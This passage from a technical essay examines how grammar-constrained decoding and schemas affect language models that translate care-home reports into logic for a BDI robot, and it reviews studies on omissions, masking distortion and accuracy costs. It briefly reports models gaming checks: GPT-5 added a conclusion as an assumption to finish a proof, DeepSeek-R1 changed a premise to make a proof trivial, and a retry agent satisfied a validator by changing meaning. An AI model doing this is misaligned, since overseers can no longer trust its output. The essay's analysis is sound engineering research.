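In the faulty output that lacks the refusal, both literals, `fallen(ahmed)` and `in_room(ahmed,kitchen)`, are true, so a carer would not find the error by comparing each one with the report. The carer would have to start from the report and look for facts that should be in the output but aren't. In the home with 300 residents and 200 rooms, the faulty output leaves out 61,098 of the 61,100 possible facts, and only one of those omissions is an error.

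Negation as failure makes this worse. When `refused_help(ahmed)` is absent, no test inside the core can distinguish a refusal that the language model lost from one that never happened. An engineer could use strong negation and let the robot call the nurse only if it believes `~refused_help(ahmed)`. A lost refusal would then leave the robot without an applicable plan, which is at least noticeable. But the robot would also call nobody for an unconscious resident who hasn't said anything, which is much worse than an unwanted visit.

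A fabricated fact can conflict with other evidence. If the robot believes `smoke(kitchen)` but the smoke detector is silent, something is probably wrong. A missing refusal causes no such conflict, and the remaining facts correctly translate an ordinary report, "Mrs Ahmed has fallen in the kitchen."

The seven outputs that only leave something out have different effects. The one that lacks just the room still makes the robot stay with Mrs Ahmed, and two others bring the nurse. The remaining four lack `fallen(ahmed)`, so the robot does nothing and it looks to the staff as if nothing has happened.

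An example from Kim and colleagues shows the same difficulty. In one of their problems, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion to be tested is that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly but couldn't prove the conclusion without a further premise linking the two, so it added the conclusion as an assumption. The researchers had saved the translation before the proof began, and a simple comparison revealed the addition. DeepSeek-R1 left out Tokyo and translated the premise as if it were about the last Olympics, which made the proof trivial. Kim and colleagues classify this as an omission. Their language-model judge didn't detect it, and there was no earlier formal version to compare the translation with, only the English text.

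### What a constraint does for the content

Chavan's study of small models, from September 2026, scored the content of the outputs as well as their form. The content scores run from 0 to 1 and are averages over the 14 tasks. The constraint that made every output satisfy its schema also raised these scores for every model that had room to improve:

| Model | Parameters | Without constraint | With XGrammar |
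|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Content improved partly because some models' unconstrained answers had been wrong only in format. The two models that had written prices as text gave the correct numbers under the constraint, and their scores on that task rose from 0 to 1.

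The missing function call was an email that the smallest model should have sent in addition to a web search. The model scored 0.200 on this task both with and without the constraint. Leaving out the email is the same kind of error as leaving out Mrs Ahmed's refusal. An engineer could make the schema require two calls for this task, but no fixed number of facts would be right for every care-home report.

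The 1-billion-parameter Llama model made both calls under XGrammar, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still received a perfect score because the function-call scoring checked only whether the required fields were present.

With so few tasks and only one run per setting, a single task can move a model's average by 7 points. The smallest model's 0.943 is what it would get with full marks on 13 tasks and 0.200 on the one with the missing call, so the largest gap left under XGrammar seems to come from one mistake. But the nonsense email suggests that the scores overlook some errors. The study is good evidence about which errors a constraint can fix, but it provides little evidence of how common the others are.

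A constraint helps less when the model already gets the format right. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of function calling with four model families. The Llama and Mistral models wrote valid calls every time without a schema, and adding one changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. The models also differed widely in how well they avoided calling a function when none was appropriate. The care-home robot needs the same ability when a report contains nothing its vocabulary can express.

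Larger errors of content appear in a test by Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, where four open models turned 300 restaurant orders into JSON. With a schema, all four produced valid output every time. An order counted as correct only if every detail was right, down to the default size:

| Model | Valid with schema | Correct without schema | Correct with schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 83.0% | 81.3% |
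| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% | 31.3% | 30.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

These figures somewhat understate how well a hybrid agent would do. In four of the ten order categories, the model had to recognise that the restaurant should not simply accept the order, for example because a customer with a peanut allergy had asked for satay noodles. A BDI agent would leave that decision to its core, which could look up the ingredients. Some models also accepted pineapple on a burger, although the menu didn't offer it. A schema that listed the permitted extras for each dish would have blocked this.

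The remaining errors are closer to those in the care home. With the schema, GPT-OSS got 93% of the simple orders right, but only 70% of those where a change applied to some of the items and 63% of those with a negation. Each category had only 30 orders. When a customer wanted two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado", Qwen3 ordered avocado in both. Both bowls and the avocado were on the menu, so even a complete list of permitted values would have allowed the order.

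*Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) also found likely errors in valid outputs, especially when models extracted information from text or answered questions about compliance with rules. An output can fit the schema and still omit people or things, or make unsupported claims. Automatic metrics flagged these errors, but human reviewers had not yet confirmed them, so the flags do not give a reliable error rate.

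### Errors that a parser can and cannot detect

Research on translation into first-order logic also distinguishes errors of form from errors of meaning. In *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning*, Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2026) list errors that a theorem prover reports automatically, such as missing brackets, variables without a quantifier, and predicates whose number of arguments changes, as in `Sees(Tiger, Mouse)` followed by `Sees(Mouse)`. The prover does not report a wrong predicate or quantifier if the formula is otherwise well formed. The researchers therefore judge meaning indirectly, by checking whether the prover reaches the right answer from the translated sentences.

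They fine-tuned four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and tested them on several datasets. On ProofWriter, which has simple and regular sentences, the prover could run 95% to 100% of the translations, and 96% to 98% of those led to the right answer. On FOLIO, a set of short stories written by experts, it could run only 58% to 66%, and only about 52% to 67% of those led to the right answer. Some right answers must have been due to chance, since there were only three possible answers. The proportion of errors that a parser misses thus depends heavily on the text. Carers' writing is more like the text in FOLIO than the text in ProofWriter, though their sentences are usually shorter than FOLIO's.

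A parser can also be a poor way to choose among several translations. Kaur, McPheat and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds*, had Llama 3.1 8B turn descriptions of positions into logic programs, and discarded any program that did not parse. The model sometimes invented a relation, such as `at("L","F",9)` for a position at nine o'clock. A fixed vocabulary would prevent that error but not another they found, in which the model translated "above N and to the right" as `top("U","N")`. The relation `top` was in the vocabulary, but so was a relation for the upper right, and the model's translation omitted "to the right".

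The closest match to a fixed vocabulary is a test by Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* They gave each model the permitted predicates and constants, with a glossary explaining them, and a solver checked whether the model's formula was logically equivalent to the reference:

| Model | 159 textbook exercises | 1,565 sentences from FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
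| o3-mini | 94% | 80% |
| Qwen3 30B | 85% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 73% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84% | 72% |

Some of the apparent errors on FOLIO are mistakes in the dataset. The researchers checked 302 sentences that both OpenAI models got wrong in every run and found that the reference formula was wrong for 93 of them. Those 93 are about 6% of all the sentences, so o3-mini's true score may be as high as 86%.

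Brunello and colleagues also had the models rank seven formulas by how well they matched a sentence. Two formulas meant the exact opposite of the sentence and should have taken the bottom two places. o3-mini ranked both there 91% of the time for the textbook exercises and 85% for FOLIO, whereas GPT-4o mini did so only 51% and 62% of the time. A weaker model may therefore fail to detect a reversed meaning even when it is given the alternatives to compare.

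### Predicate errors in rules and goals

Translating rules into temporal logic is harder than translating care reports, because a rule also states when things must happen. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 software requirements, five times each. GPT-5.2 was right on its first attempt 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. About a quarter of all 450 formulas were wrong. The researchers noted 137 faults in them, and omission was the most common:

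| Fault | Count |
|---|---|
| Part of the requirement is missing | 32 |
| Badly formulated proposition | 29 |
| Formula can be true when the requirement is violated | 23 |
| Missing temporal operator | 18 |
| Proposition defined but not used | 12 |
| Proposition written in the negative | 8 |
| Implication that the requirement does not contain | 7 |
| Wrong use of an operator | 6 |
| Wrong syntax | 2 |

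A proposition is a basic statement such as "the connection is open", and the models had to invent their own. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest that supplying the propositions in advance might improve accuracy. Doing so could help with at most 49 of the faults, those in the three rows about propositions, but not with the omissions. One requirement was that only the person who started a call may talk, while everyone else may only listen. Many formulas covered the caller or the listeners but not both, and only 27% of the formulas for this requirement were right.

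Older models had more trouble with names. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o got only 8.3% of its temporal-logic translations right, and 14.7% after seeing five examples. Its main error was using propositions that did not match the ones in its context. A mask would have blocked any that were not on the allowed list.

*U-Define* gives a rough idea of how many predicate errors a fixed vocabulary might remove. This planning assistant checks plans against rules that users write in ordinary language, which a fine-tuned Llama model with 7 billion parameters translates into temporal logic. In a sample of 36 rules, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 13 predicates with the wrong wording, such as `mom_external_battery_charger` for `mom_takes_battery_charger`, and 4 with unnecessary detail. A fixed list of names would prevent all 17. In 4 other cases the model dropped part of a condition. One rule required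 that the cook get a snack during the cooking, but the formula only required a snack at some point, so a plan that served the snack after dinner would pass the check.

Another part of *U-Define* used GPT-4 to convert finished plans into input for a model checker. Three plans with 55 steps contained three errors, all in the predicates. For a step about dicing tomatoes and basil, the model chose `prepping_mixing` instead of `chopping_cutting`. Both names are plausible for kitchen work, and a mask that permitted both would not have prevented the error. Lee and colleagues report accuracies of 83.12% for the rules and 97.4% for the plans, but these figures measure how similar the text was to a human translation. They don't show how often the meaning was right, because a formula that lacks only a negation sign is almost identical to the correct one but means the opposite.

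Planning goals are simpler than rules because they only describe a desired state. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals, most of them written by people who had never used a planning language. The prompt listed the available predicates and objects. The models were right in 92% to 96% of cases, and only one of the 540 answers had a syntax error.

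Half of the goals could not be expressed in the vocabulary, and the models were supposed to say so. Each model still wrote a goal for two to four of these, for a total of 18 errors. The models also wrongly declared a goal impossible to express 9 times. The published percentages imply about 33 errors, so only about 5 were goals that the models could have expressed but got wrong. These models were worse at judging whether the vocabulary fitted a request than at using it.

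The care-home robot's vocabulary cannot express the report "Mrs Ahmed refused lunch." If the model turns it into `refused_help(ahmed)`, the robot won't call the nurse the next time she falls. Balyo and colleagues had many more errors of this kind with an early version of their prompt, and reduced them by listing reasons why a goal might be impossible to express. The robot's glossary could include a similar list for reports.

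### How far the gap has closed

Most of these figures come from small models or models at least a year old. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives a better indication of the current state because it covers two leading models from the second half of 2026. The models had to translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. Lean's compiler detects malformed statements but cannot check whether a statement means the same as the English original, so language models judged the meaning.

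Given one attempt per statement, GPT-5.2 translated 21% of the statements acceptably, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated 83% acceptably. The judge rejected 54 of the two newer models' compiled translations, but a closer review found real errors in only 4. Even if all 4 came from the same model, they would be 1.8% of its translations. For eight older systems, the gap between the compile rate and the judges' acceptance rate ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points, and real errors made up most of the gap for seven of them.

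The published percentages also imply that about two dozen of the newer models' translations did not compile, so malformed output was more common for these models than confirmed errors of meaning. This would not happen in the care home, because Lean is far more complicated than a list of twelve literals, but it shows that correct form is not always easier to produce than correct meaning.

The true error rate is probably somewhat higher than 1.8%. The closer review covered only rejected translations. When human experts checked accepted translations by older systems, about 4% were wrong, though the newer models probably make fewer such errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two reviewers, so it partly reviewed its own work, although the researchers had first tested the review method against human judgements.

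Zhang and colleagues also built an agent around GPT-5.2 that received Lean's error messages and could try again. It got 87.2% of the statements to compile, but the judges accepted only 57.7%, and human reviewers confirmed errors in 23.8%. The error messages caused most of the increase in statements that compiled, but nearly half of the additional ones did not have an acceptable meaning. Engineers who use a validator and retries instead of masking therefore risk that a model will satisfy the validator by changing what the output means.

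Mathematical statements are usually complete and precise, whereas a carer may write "she's down again, says leave her" in a care report and expect the reader to know who and where. No published test of the newest models seems to cover such reports. Errors from misreading a clear sentence have probably become rare, but a better model cannot recover information the carer never wrote down.

A care home that keeps residents' data on its own computers may also have to use a small model instead of the newest ones, in which case the results for small models still apply. If the robot reads 30 reports a day, an error rate of 1.8% would mean about one misread report every two days, and a rate of 20% would mean six every day. Most of these errors would not involve a fall, but the robot could not identify the ones that did.

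## Errors that the constraint itself introduces

A language model can misread a report with or without a grammar, but some errors occur only because the mask blocked what the model would otherwise have written. The robot's core then receives a valid literal to which the model assigned a low probability, and the validator accepts it.

### How masking can reverse a meaning

Suppose the model is translating the report that Mrs Ahmed told Mrs Brown not to call anyone. It has written `fallen(ahmed)` and `in_room(ahmed,kitchen)`, and a third literal comes next. The earlier masking example treated each predicate name as a single token. Here each name takes two tokens, and the model's own probabilities are as follows:

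| First token | Second token | Whole name | In the vocabulary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `asked_` (0.6) | `not_to_call` (0.9) | 0.54 | no |
| `asked_` (0.6) | `for_help` (0.1) | 0.06 | yes |
| `refused_` (0.4) | `help` (0.9) | 0.36 | yes |
| `refused_` (0.4) | anything else (0.1) | 0.04 | no |

`asked_not_to_call` describes the situation well, and `refused_help` is the robot's term for the same thing. Only `asked_for_help` is plainly wrong, and the model assigns it a probability of just 6%.

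At the first step, the mask allows both `asked_` and `refused_`, because each can grow into an allowed name, so their probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4. If the software draws `asked_`, the only allowed continuation is `for_help`, and renormalizing raises its probability from 0.1 to 1. The robot therefore receives `asked_for_help(ahmed)` 60% of the time, although the model gives this name only 0.06/0.42, or about 14%, of the total probability of allowed names. If the software always takes the most likely token, the robot receives this name every time. The robot then calls the nurse and goes to the kitchen, even though the name the model was most likely to write meant the opposite.

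Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the general formula. If Zₜ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t, masking produces an allowed output y with probability

q(y) = p(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Masking gives `asked_for_help` a probability of 0.06 / (1 × 0.1) = 0.6 and `refused_help` a probability of 0.36 / (1 × 0.9) = 0.4. A fair choice among the allowed outputs would instead divide 0.06 and 0.36 by the same number, their sum of 0.42. Masking divides by a smaller number on paths where it blocks more, so it favours the outputs on those paths. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states that a correct method must weight each token by the probability that the model will go on to complete a valid output after it.

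The distortion can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues) describes a grammar for strings of five binary digits in which a string that starts with 0 must continue with zeros. It allows 17 strings, one starting with 0 and 16 starting with 1. If the model assigns every five-digit binary string the same probability, `00000` should come up one time in 17, but masking produces it half the time.

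The blocked name doesn't have to be the opposite of the permitted one. If a carer types that Mrs Ahmed has fallen asleep in her chair, the model might write `fallen` as the start of `fallen_asleep`. That name isn't in the vocabulary, so the mask permits only an opening bracket after `fallen`, and the robot calls the nurse as if Mrs Ahmed had had a fall.

A validator that rejects bad outputs and starts again from scratch avoids the distortion, but it soon becomes slow as more literals can fail. It would discard 58% of attempts at the third literal, so it would need 2.4 attempts on average, and 86% of those it accepted would be `refused_help`. If each of three literals had the same odds, only 7% of attempts would pass, and the average would rise to about 13 or 14.

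### Corrections and their costs

Several methods try to keep masking's guarantee of valid output while restoring the model's own preferences among the allowed outputs. Park and colleagues named this goal grammar-aligned decoding in 2024. An exact calculation is usually infeasible because it requires the total probability of all valid continuations, so the methods estimate that total.

The ASAp algorithm learns from its own samples. It draws the first sample with ordinary masking. If that sample contains `asked_`, ASAp records that the grammar excluded 90% of what followed and makes `asked_` less likely next time. The estimates improve with each sample, but the robot needs only one translation of each report, so it would have to generate several and discard the early ones.

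Sequential Monte Carlo, which the grammar engine in Ying and colleagues' maze study used, generates many outputs in parallel. Out of 100 outputs, about 60 would start with `asked_` and 40 with `refused_`. After the second token, each output is weighted by the probability the model gave to the tokens the mask allowed, which is 0.1 for the first group and 0.9 for the second. The groups' total weights are then 6 and 36, and resampling in proportion to weight restores the 14% and 86%. The model has to run for every output. Using fewer outputs saves computation but makes the result depend more on chance. With five outputs, there is an 8% chance that all of them start with `asked_`, in which case reweighting cannot recover `refused_help`.

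SHIM, the method of Özgü and colleagues, learns a correction before deployment. The language model writes 1,000 outputs without a constraint, and a parser labels each as valid or invalid. From these, a small statistical model learns to estimate how likely a token is to lead to a valid output, given the parser's current state. During generation, the software multiplies each permitted token's probability by this estimate. In the example, the ideal factors would be 0.1 for `asked_` and 0.9 for `refused_`.

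Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 14 grammars for expressions about binary numbers. They measured how far each method's output probabilities were from the model's own probabilities for valid outputs.

| Method | Average time per output | Closer to the model than masking |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 2.97 s | |
| ASAp | 16.62 s | 3 of 14 grammars |
| SHIM with logistic regression | 2.52 s | 12 of 14 grammars |
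| SHIM with a small neural network | 3.64 s | 11 of 14 grammars |

ASAp did poorly partly because it was so slow that the researchers had to stop it after 100 samples per grammar. The simpler version of SHIM was faster than masking because it less often took a path that forced a long output. In a smaller test with four database queries, SHIM came closer to the model than masking did on three, and masking came closer on the fourth.

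SHIM would probably help the care-home robot less, because its correction depends on the parser's state and the candidate token but not on the carer's report. `asked_` nearly always leads to a valid name after a request for help and rarely does after a refusal, but SHIM would apply roughly the same factor in both cases.

With only five predicate names, a simpler method is to have the software compute the probability of each complete name and choose among those, which gives exactly 14% and 86%. Renaming the predicate to `wants_help` would also help, because the mask would then block `asked_` at the first step and `refused_help` would be by far the most likely name left. The engineer needs access to the token probabilities to compute the probabilities of complete names, but can rename a predicate even when using a commercial service.

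None of these corrections makes the model's judgement better. They only stop masking from overriding it.

### Facts that fit no predicate

Masking did raise the probability of the right name in the example, from 0.36 to 0.40. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that, for a given prompt and line of reasoning, masking can't lower the probability of the correct output as long as the grammar permits it. But their measure of accuracy treats invalid and false outputs as equally bad. For the robot, a false output is worse, because a validator can discard an invalid one. Masking raised the probability of the false `asked_for_help` tenfold, from 0.06 to 0.60.

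The proof also doesn't apply if the grammar excludes the correct output. Suppose a carer types "Mrs Ahmed's speech is slurred", which may be a sign of a stroke. No literal in the robot's vocabulary expresses this, and the outcome depends on what else the grammar permits:

| Grammar | Likely output | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Requires at least one literal | `asked_for_help(ahmed)` or `fallen(ahmed)` | acts on a false belief |
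| Allows an empty list | nothing | nothing |
| Also has `other_event(P)` | `other_event(ahmed)` | calls a carer |

An engineer might try to prevent omissions by requiring at least one literal, which in JSON Schema takes only a minimum length for the list. But then even a report about the weather, which no predicate fits, produces a false belief. For the slurred speech, a false `fallen(ahmed)` would at least bring the nurse, who would look for injuries from a fall, whereas a false `refused_help(ahmed)` would bring nobody.

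The care-home grammar allows an empty list, which is safer because the robot acquires no false belief. But an empty list is very dangerous when the report is of a possible stroke, because the carer may assume that the robot has passed the message on when the report has been lost.

The predicate `other_event(P)` gives the model a way to report that something has happened to a person that the vocabulary can't describe. ChatBDI similarly tells the user when no literal is close enough to the message. The care-home robot should alert a human instead of just asking the carer to rephrase, since no rephrasing would fit. It needs a new plan:

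```
+other_event(P) <- call_carer(P); -other_event(P)
```

The plan deletes the belief after the call because adding a belief that the robot already holds creates no event. Without the deletion, the robot would call somebody for Mrs Ahmed's slurred speech but ignore her chest pain the following week. The plan also has no context, so an earlier refusal of help after a fall doesn't block it.

With two residents, the new predicate adds two facts, bringing the total to 14. That gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 belief sets, four times as many as before. The engineer has to run the model checker again and also prove that whenever the robot believes `other_event(ahmed)`, it eventually calls a carer for her. The proof doesn't depend on what the event was. The robot can forward the carer's original words without examining them, so that the person who comes knows what to look for.

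Even `other_event` doesn't cover everything. A report of a broken window may not name a resident, so it would need a version of the predicate without an argument. If the model uses the predicate for trivial remarks, such as comments about lunch, staff will stop responding to the calls, so the glossary in the prompt should state which events matter.

The glossary also has to make the model likely to write `other_event`. Suppose that without a glossary the model would start with `slurred_speech` at probability 0.90, `fallen` at 0.04, the end marker at 0.04 and `other_event` at 0.02. After masking removes `slurred_speech`, the robot would receive `other_event` only 20% of the time.

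### Lost probability as a warning sign

In that example the mask removed 90% of the model's probability at a single step, and a program that records this figure could alert staff. The figure also distinguishes two kinds of empty output. After a report about the weather, the model stops by itself and the mask removes almost nothing, whereas after a report of slurred speech, the output is empty only because the mask blocked nearly everything else.

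The signal also catches literals that reverse the meaning. The mask keeps only 0.1 of the probability when the model generates `asked_for_help`, but 0.9 when it generates `refused_help`. A program that alerted staff when this value fell below 0.5 would stop the wrong literal, `asked_for_help`, and let the correct one through.

Reddy and colleagues call the remaining probability the "feasible mass". To choose among several outputs, they add up its logarithm over all steps and keep the output with the highest sum. If the robot's program drew five candidates for the third literal and kept the one with the highest sum, it would choose `refused_help` whenever that name appeared at least once, which would happen 92% of the time.

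A low feasible mass doesn't always indicate a problem, however. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a model had to put the solution of an equation into a JSON object. The feasible mass was close to zero for the first few tokens because the model would have started with an ordinary sentence instead of a brace. An engineer should therefore measure feasible mass only where the model chooses a predicate or an argument. Synonyms also cause false alarms. In the earlier example with `collapsed`, the mask removed half of the probability, although `fallen` was a good translation. Recording which token the mask blocked would help, because a person can tell a harmless block such as `collapsed` from a harmful one such as `slurred`.

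A confident mistake within the vocabulary produces no warning signal. For example, if the model turns "Mrs Ahmed refused lunch" into `refused_help(ahmed)`, every token is permitted and the mask removes very little probability.

### True, false and unknown

Another weakness of the list of literals is that the model can leave out a fact without marking it false or unknown. The engineer could instead give each resident in the report a field for each predicate and require the model to enter `true`, `false` or `unknown`. This prevents omissions, though the model can still enter the wrong value.

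Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, go further and ask two separate questions about each statement, whether the model can verify it and whether it can refute it. For the robot, these would become questions about the report:

| Does the report state it? | Does the report deny it? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true |
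| no | yes | false |
| no | no | unknown |
| yes | yes | contradictory |

Allen and colleagues tested the method on a model's general knowledge, not on reports. For example, their model could neither verify nor refute the claim that the discovery of America took place in 1492, since people disagree about who discovered it. On two sets of factual questions, the method scored about 6 percentage points better than asking a single question, on a measure that averages over the possible verdicts. Part of the tradeoff was that it gave no verdict in uncertain or contradictory cases. This might be an advantage for the robot, because a person could look at exactly those cases.

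An explicit `false` would also let the program remove an old belief about a refusal when a new report led the model to enter `false` for `refused_help`. But the model would then have to distinguish `false` from `unknown` reliably. If it entered `false` whenever a report didn't mention a refusal, the program would delete a refusal that still stood after receiving a note about breakfast.

The extra values need not enlarge the proof much. The core would have 3¹² = 531,441 belief sets if it stored three values for all twelve facts, but 9,216 if it did so only for `refused_help`. If the program outside the core treats `unknown` as no change, the core still has 4,096. None of these values helps with slurred speech, because no field covers it.

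### What a name means to the model

The core treats a predicate name as an arbitrary string, so an engineer could replace `refused_help` with `x17` throughout the program and every proof would still hold. But a language model interprets the name as a word with a meaning, which may not be the one the designer intended.

Planning tasks show how much language models depend on names. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a model to invent misleading names for the actions, predicates and objects in these tasks. A conventional planning program would have solved the renamed tasks just as before, but language models' success fell by over 70% in some cases. The names were chosen to do harm, so ordinary bad names should reduce success much less.

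Even renaming a schema field can change a model's accuracy. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) tested seven models on arithmetic problems, using a JSON schema with one field for the working and one for the answer. In one version the first field was named `steps`, and in the other its name was an instruction to solve the problem step by step and show all reasoning. Replacing `steps` with the instruction in the decoder's schema alone raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 81% to 89%, but lowered that of Llama 3.2 3B from 60% to 48%. When the prompt also contained the longer name, the Llama model reached 68%. On a harder set of problems, most differences were too small to be conclusive.

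This is because the model has to write the field's name before its value, so the name is part of the text from which it predicts the value, even if the mask forced every character of the name. Le's results also suggest that a name in the schema should match the one in the prompt, at least for some models.

The designer of the care-home robot uses `refused_help` for a person who doesn't want the nurse after a fall. A model might reasonably apply it to a resident who prefers to button her own cardigan. The name `refused_nurse` would be narrower, and a line in the glossary could exclude other kinds of help. The engineer should then test the model on reports that come close to each predicate but don't match it, such as a refused lunch, a person who has fallen ill, or steam in the kitchen.

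### Do constraints make models less accurate?

Tam and colleagues started this dispute in 2024 with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, which reported that models reasoned less accurately inside a JSON schema than in free text. Dottxt, the company behind Outlines, replied in the same year with *Say What You Mean*. As Nguyen and colleagues summarise it, the reply blamed unfair comparisons between the constrained and unconstrained settings. Later studies therefore separate the cost of asking for a format in the prompt from the cost of enforcing it with a mask, but they still disagree about which is larger:

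| Study | Effect of asking for the format | Further effect of masking |
|---|---|---|
| *The Format Tax* | −3.9 points on average | −1.6 points on average |
| Reddy and colleagues | −0.2 to −5.2 points | −9.4 to −27.6 points |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | small, or an improvement | −1.2, −4.4 and −25.3 points |

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles in four formats. Of the 39 combinations with a significant loss or gain, 36 already showed it without masking. Reddy and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they tested six open models on competition mathematics. The three figures in *Inference for Reasoning Models* are for three models that solved arithmetic problems. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest loss of those three, but the smallest loss in the experiment by Reddy and colleagues.

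So the errors a constraint introduces don't depend on the model alone. According to *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a measurement describes the model, prompt, decoding algorithm, schema and validation together. Differences between the schemas may well explain part of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues always gave the model a field for its reasoning. The worked example in Reddy and colleagues has only an answer field, so the model has to produce the solution without writing out any steps first.

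The worst results come from *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026). Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters solved 77% to 85% of a set of arithmetic problems in free text. With masking, they gave a correct answer in valid JSON for only 15% to 52%, and took several times as long. Without masking, but with a prompt optimized by another model, they reached 84% to 87%. However, the prompt in the masked runs didn't describe the format, so the models had to write JSON without being told to. Lee and colleagues left this setting out of their study because it produces incoherent output. The result is a good reason to explain the vocabulary in the prompt, but a poor estimate of how much masking hurts performance when the prompt does explain it. Galeone and colleagues also developed the prompt optimizer that performed best.

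The evidence on the other side comes from tasks that look more like the robot's. Omelchenko and Strukov (2025), in *Impact of decoding methods in LLMs*, had ten open models plan for an agent in Minigrid, a simple grid world where it has to find a key and open a door. The grammar permitted plans of one to seven steps, built from five actions and three kinds of object. The score was the share of the correct plan that a model got right before its first mistake. With masking, it changed as follows, averaged over three environments:

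| Model | Relative change in score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +151% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | +70% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | +45% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | +19% |
| Gemma 3 4B | +4.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | +3.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | −1.4% |

The tenth model, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, scored zero without a mask, so its percentage gain can't be calculated. Without the mask, some models wrote broken JSON, and both DeepSeek models reasoned for so long in the hardest environment that they reached the token limit before giving a plan. Models that already planned well gained almost nothing from the mask. The large gains therefore don't show that the mask improved any model's planning.

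Masking also made planning 17 to 25 times faster for Qwen3 4B, while Galeone and colleagues found masking 3.6 to 8.2 times slower than free text. In Minigrid, the mask cut out long reasoning that the models had been instructed to omit, which saved far more time than masking could add.

Translation into logic is even closer to the robot's task. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers* (Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski, 2025) found that a grammar can improve this translation. Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to fewer malformed outputs. Reddy and colleagues, who found the largest losses in mathematics, also found a clear gain in translation. On the FOLIO stories, their six models got at most 1% right with prompting alone and 15% to 23% with masking.

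Lee and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the format fits the task. In a mathematics problem, the braces and field names contribute nothing to the solution. In the care home, a correct translation is a list of permitted literals, and the argument types exclude some wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues found the most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, from constraints that exclude wrong answers like this, such as requiring exactly four letters when the answer had four.

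The age of the model also matters. Three newer commercial models in *The Format Tax* lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, and little or none when a mask enforced JSON. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on mathematics when the mask enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with phrases such as a promise to solve the problem. The researchers suspect that its training had covered only JSON. A care home that uses a current commercial model with a JSON schema can probably ignore the loss, but one that runs a small open model should measure it on its own reports.

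### Reasoning freely before the constrained answer

When masking lowers accuracy, the most reliable remedy is to let the model reason in free text and apply the mask only to the final answer. In Reddy and colleagues' version, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, the model first writes a draft with no constraint. It then receives the original input and the draft, and writes the final output under the mask.

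The draft helps because the probability of each token depends on all the text before it. If the robot's model first writes that Mrs Ahmed fell in the kitchen and refused help, the probability of `asked_` at the start of the third literal might drop from 0.6 to 0.05. The same mask would still turn every `asked_` into `asked_for_help`, but this could now happen at most 5% of the time.

A draft also gives the model room for intermediate steps. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a model solving 3(2x − 1) = 81 under the mask alone answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it wrote a draft first, it solved for x and answered 14. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of structured outputs were shorter than the same model's free answers, and that correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most.

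Drafting raised the share of arithmetic problems with a correct answer in valid form from 15% to 39% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. For the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, the share rose from 86% to 95%. On FOLIO, the gains over plain masking were between 1 and 12 points. Lee and colleagues got similar results by having models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call. This significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2. Hidden reasoning before a single answer improved results in 43 comparisons but worsened them in 11.

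Drafting takes time and tokens. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a separate formatting call nearly doubles the number of tokens. In another method they tested, the model reasons freely until a special token switches the mask on, which added fewer than 15 tokens. The model can also reason in a field inside the JSON object. This field has to come before the one for beliefs, since a model that writes the literals first can only justify them afterwards. Reasoning inside JSON works less consistently. On a task about the last letters of names, Qwen3.5 9B got 77% right when it reasoned inside JSON and 92% when it reasoned freely first, but Qwen3 8B did better inside JSON (78%) than when it reasoned freely (74%).

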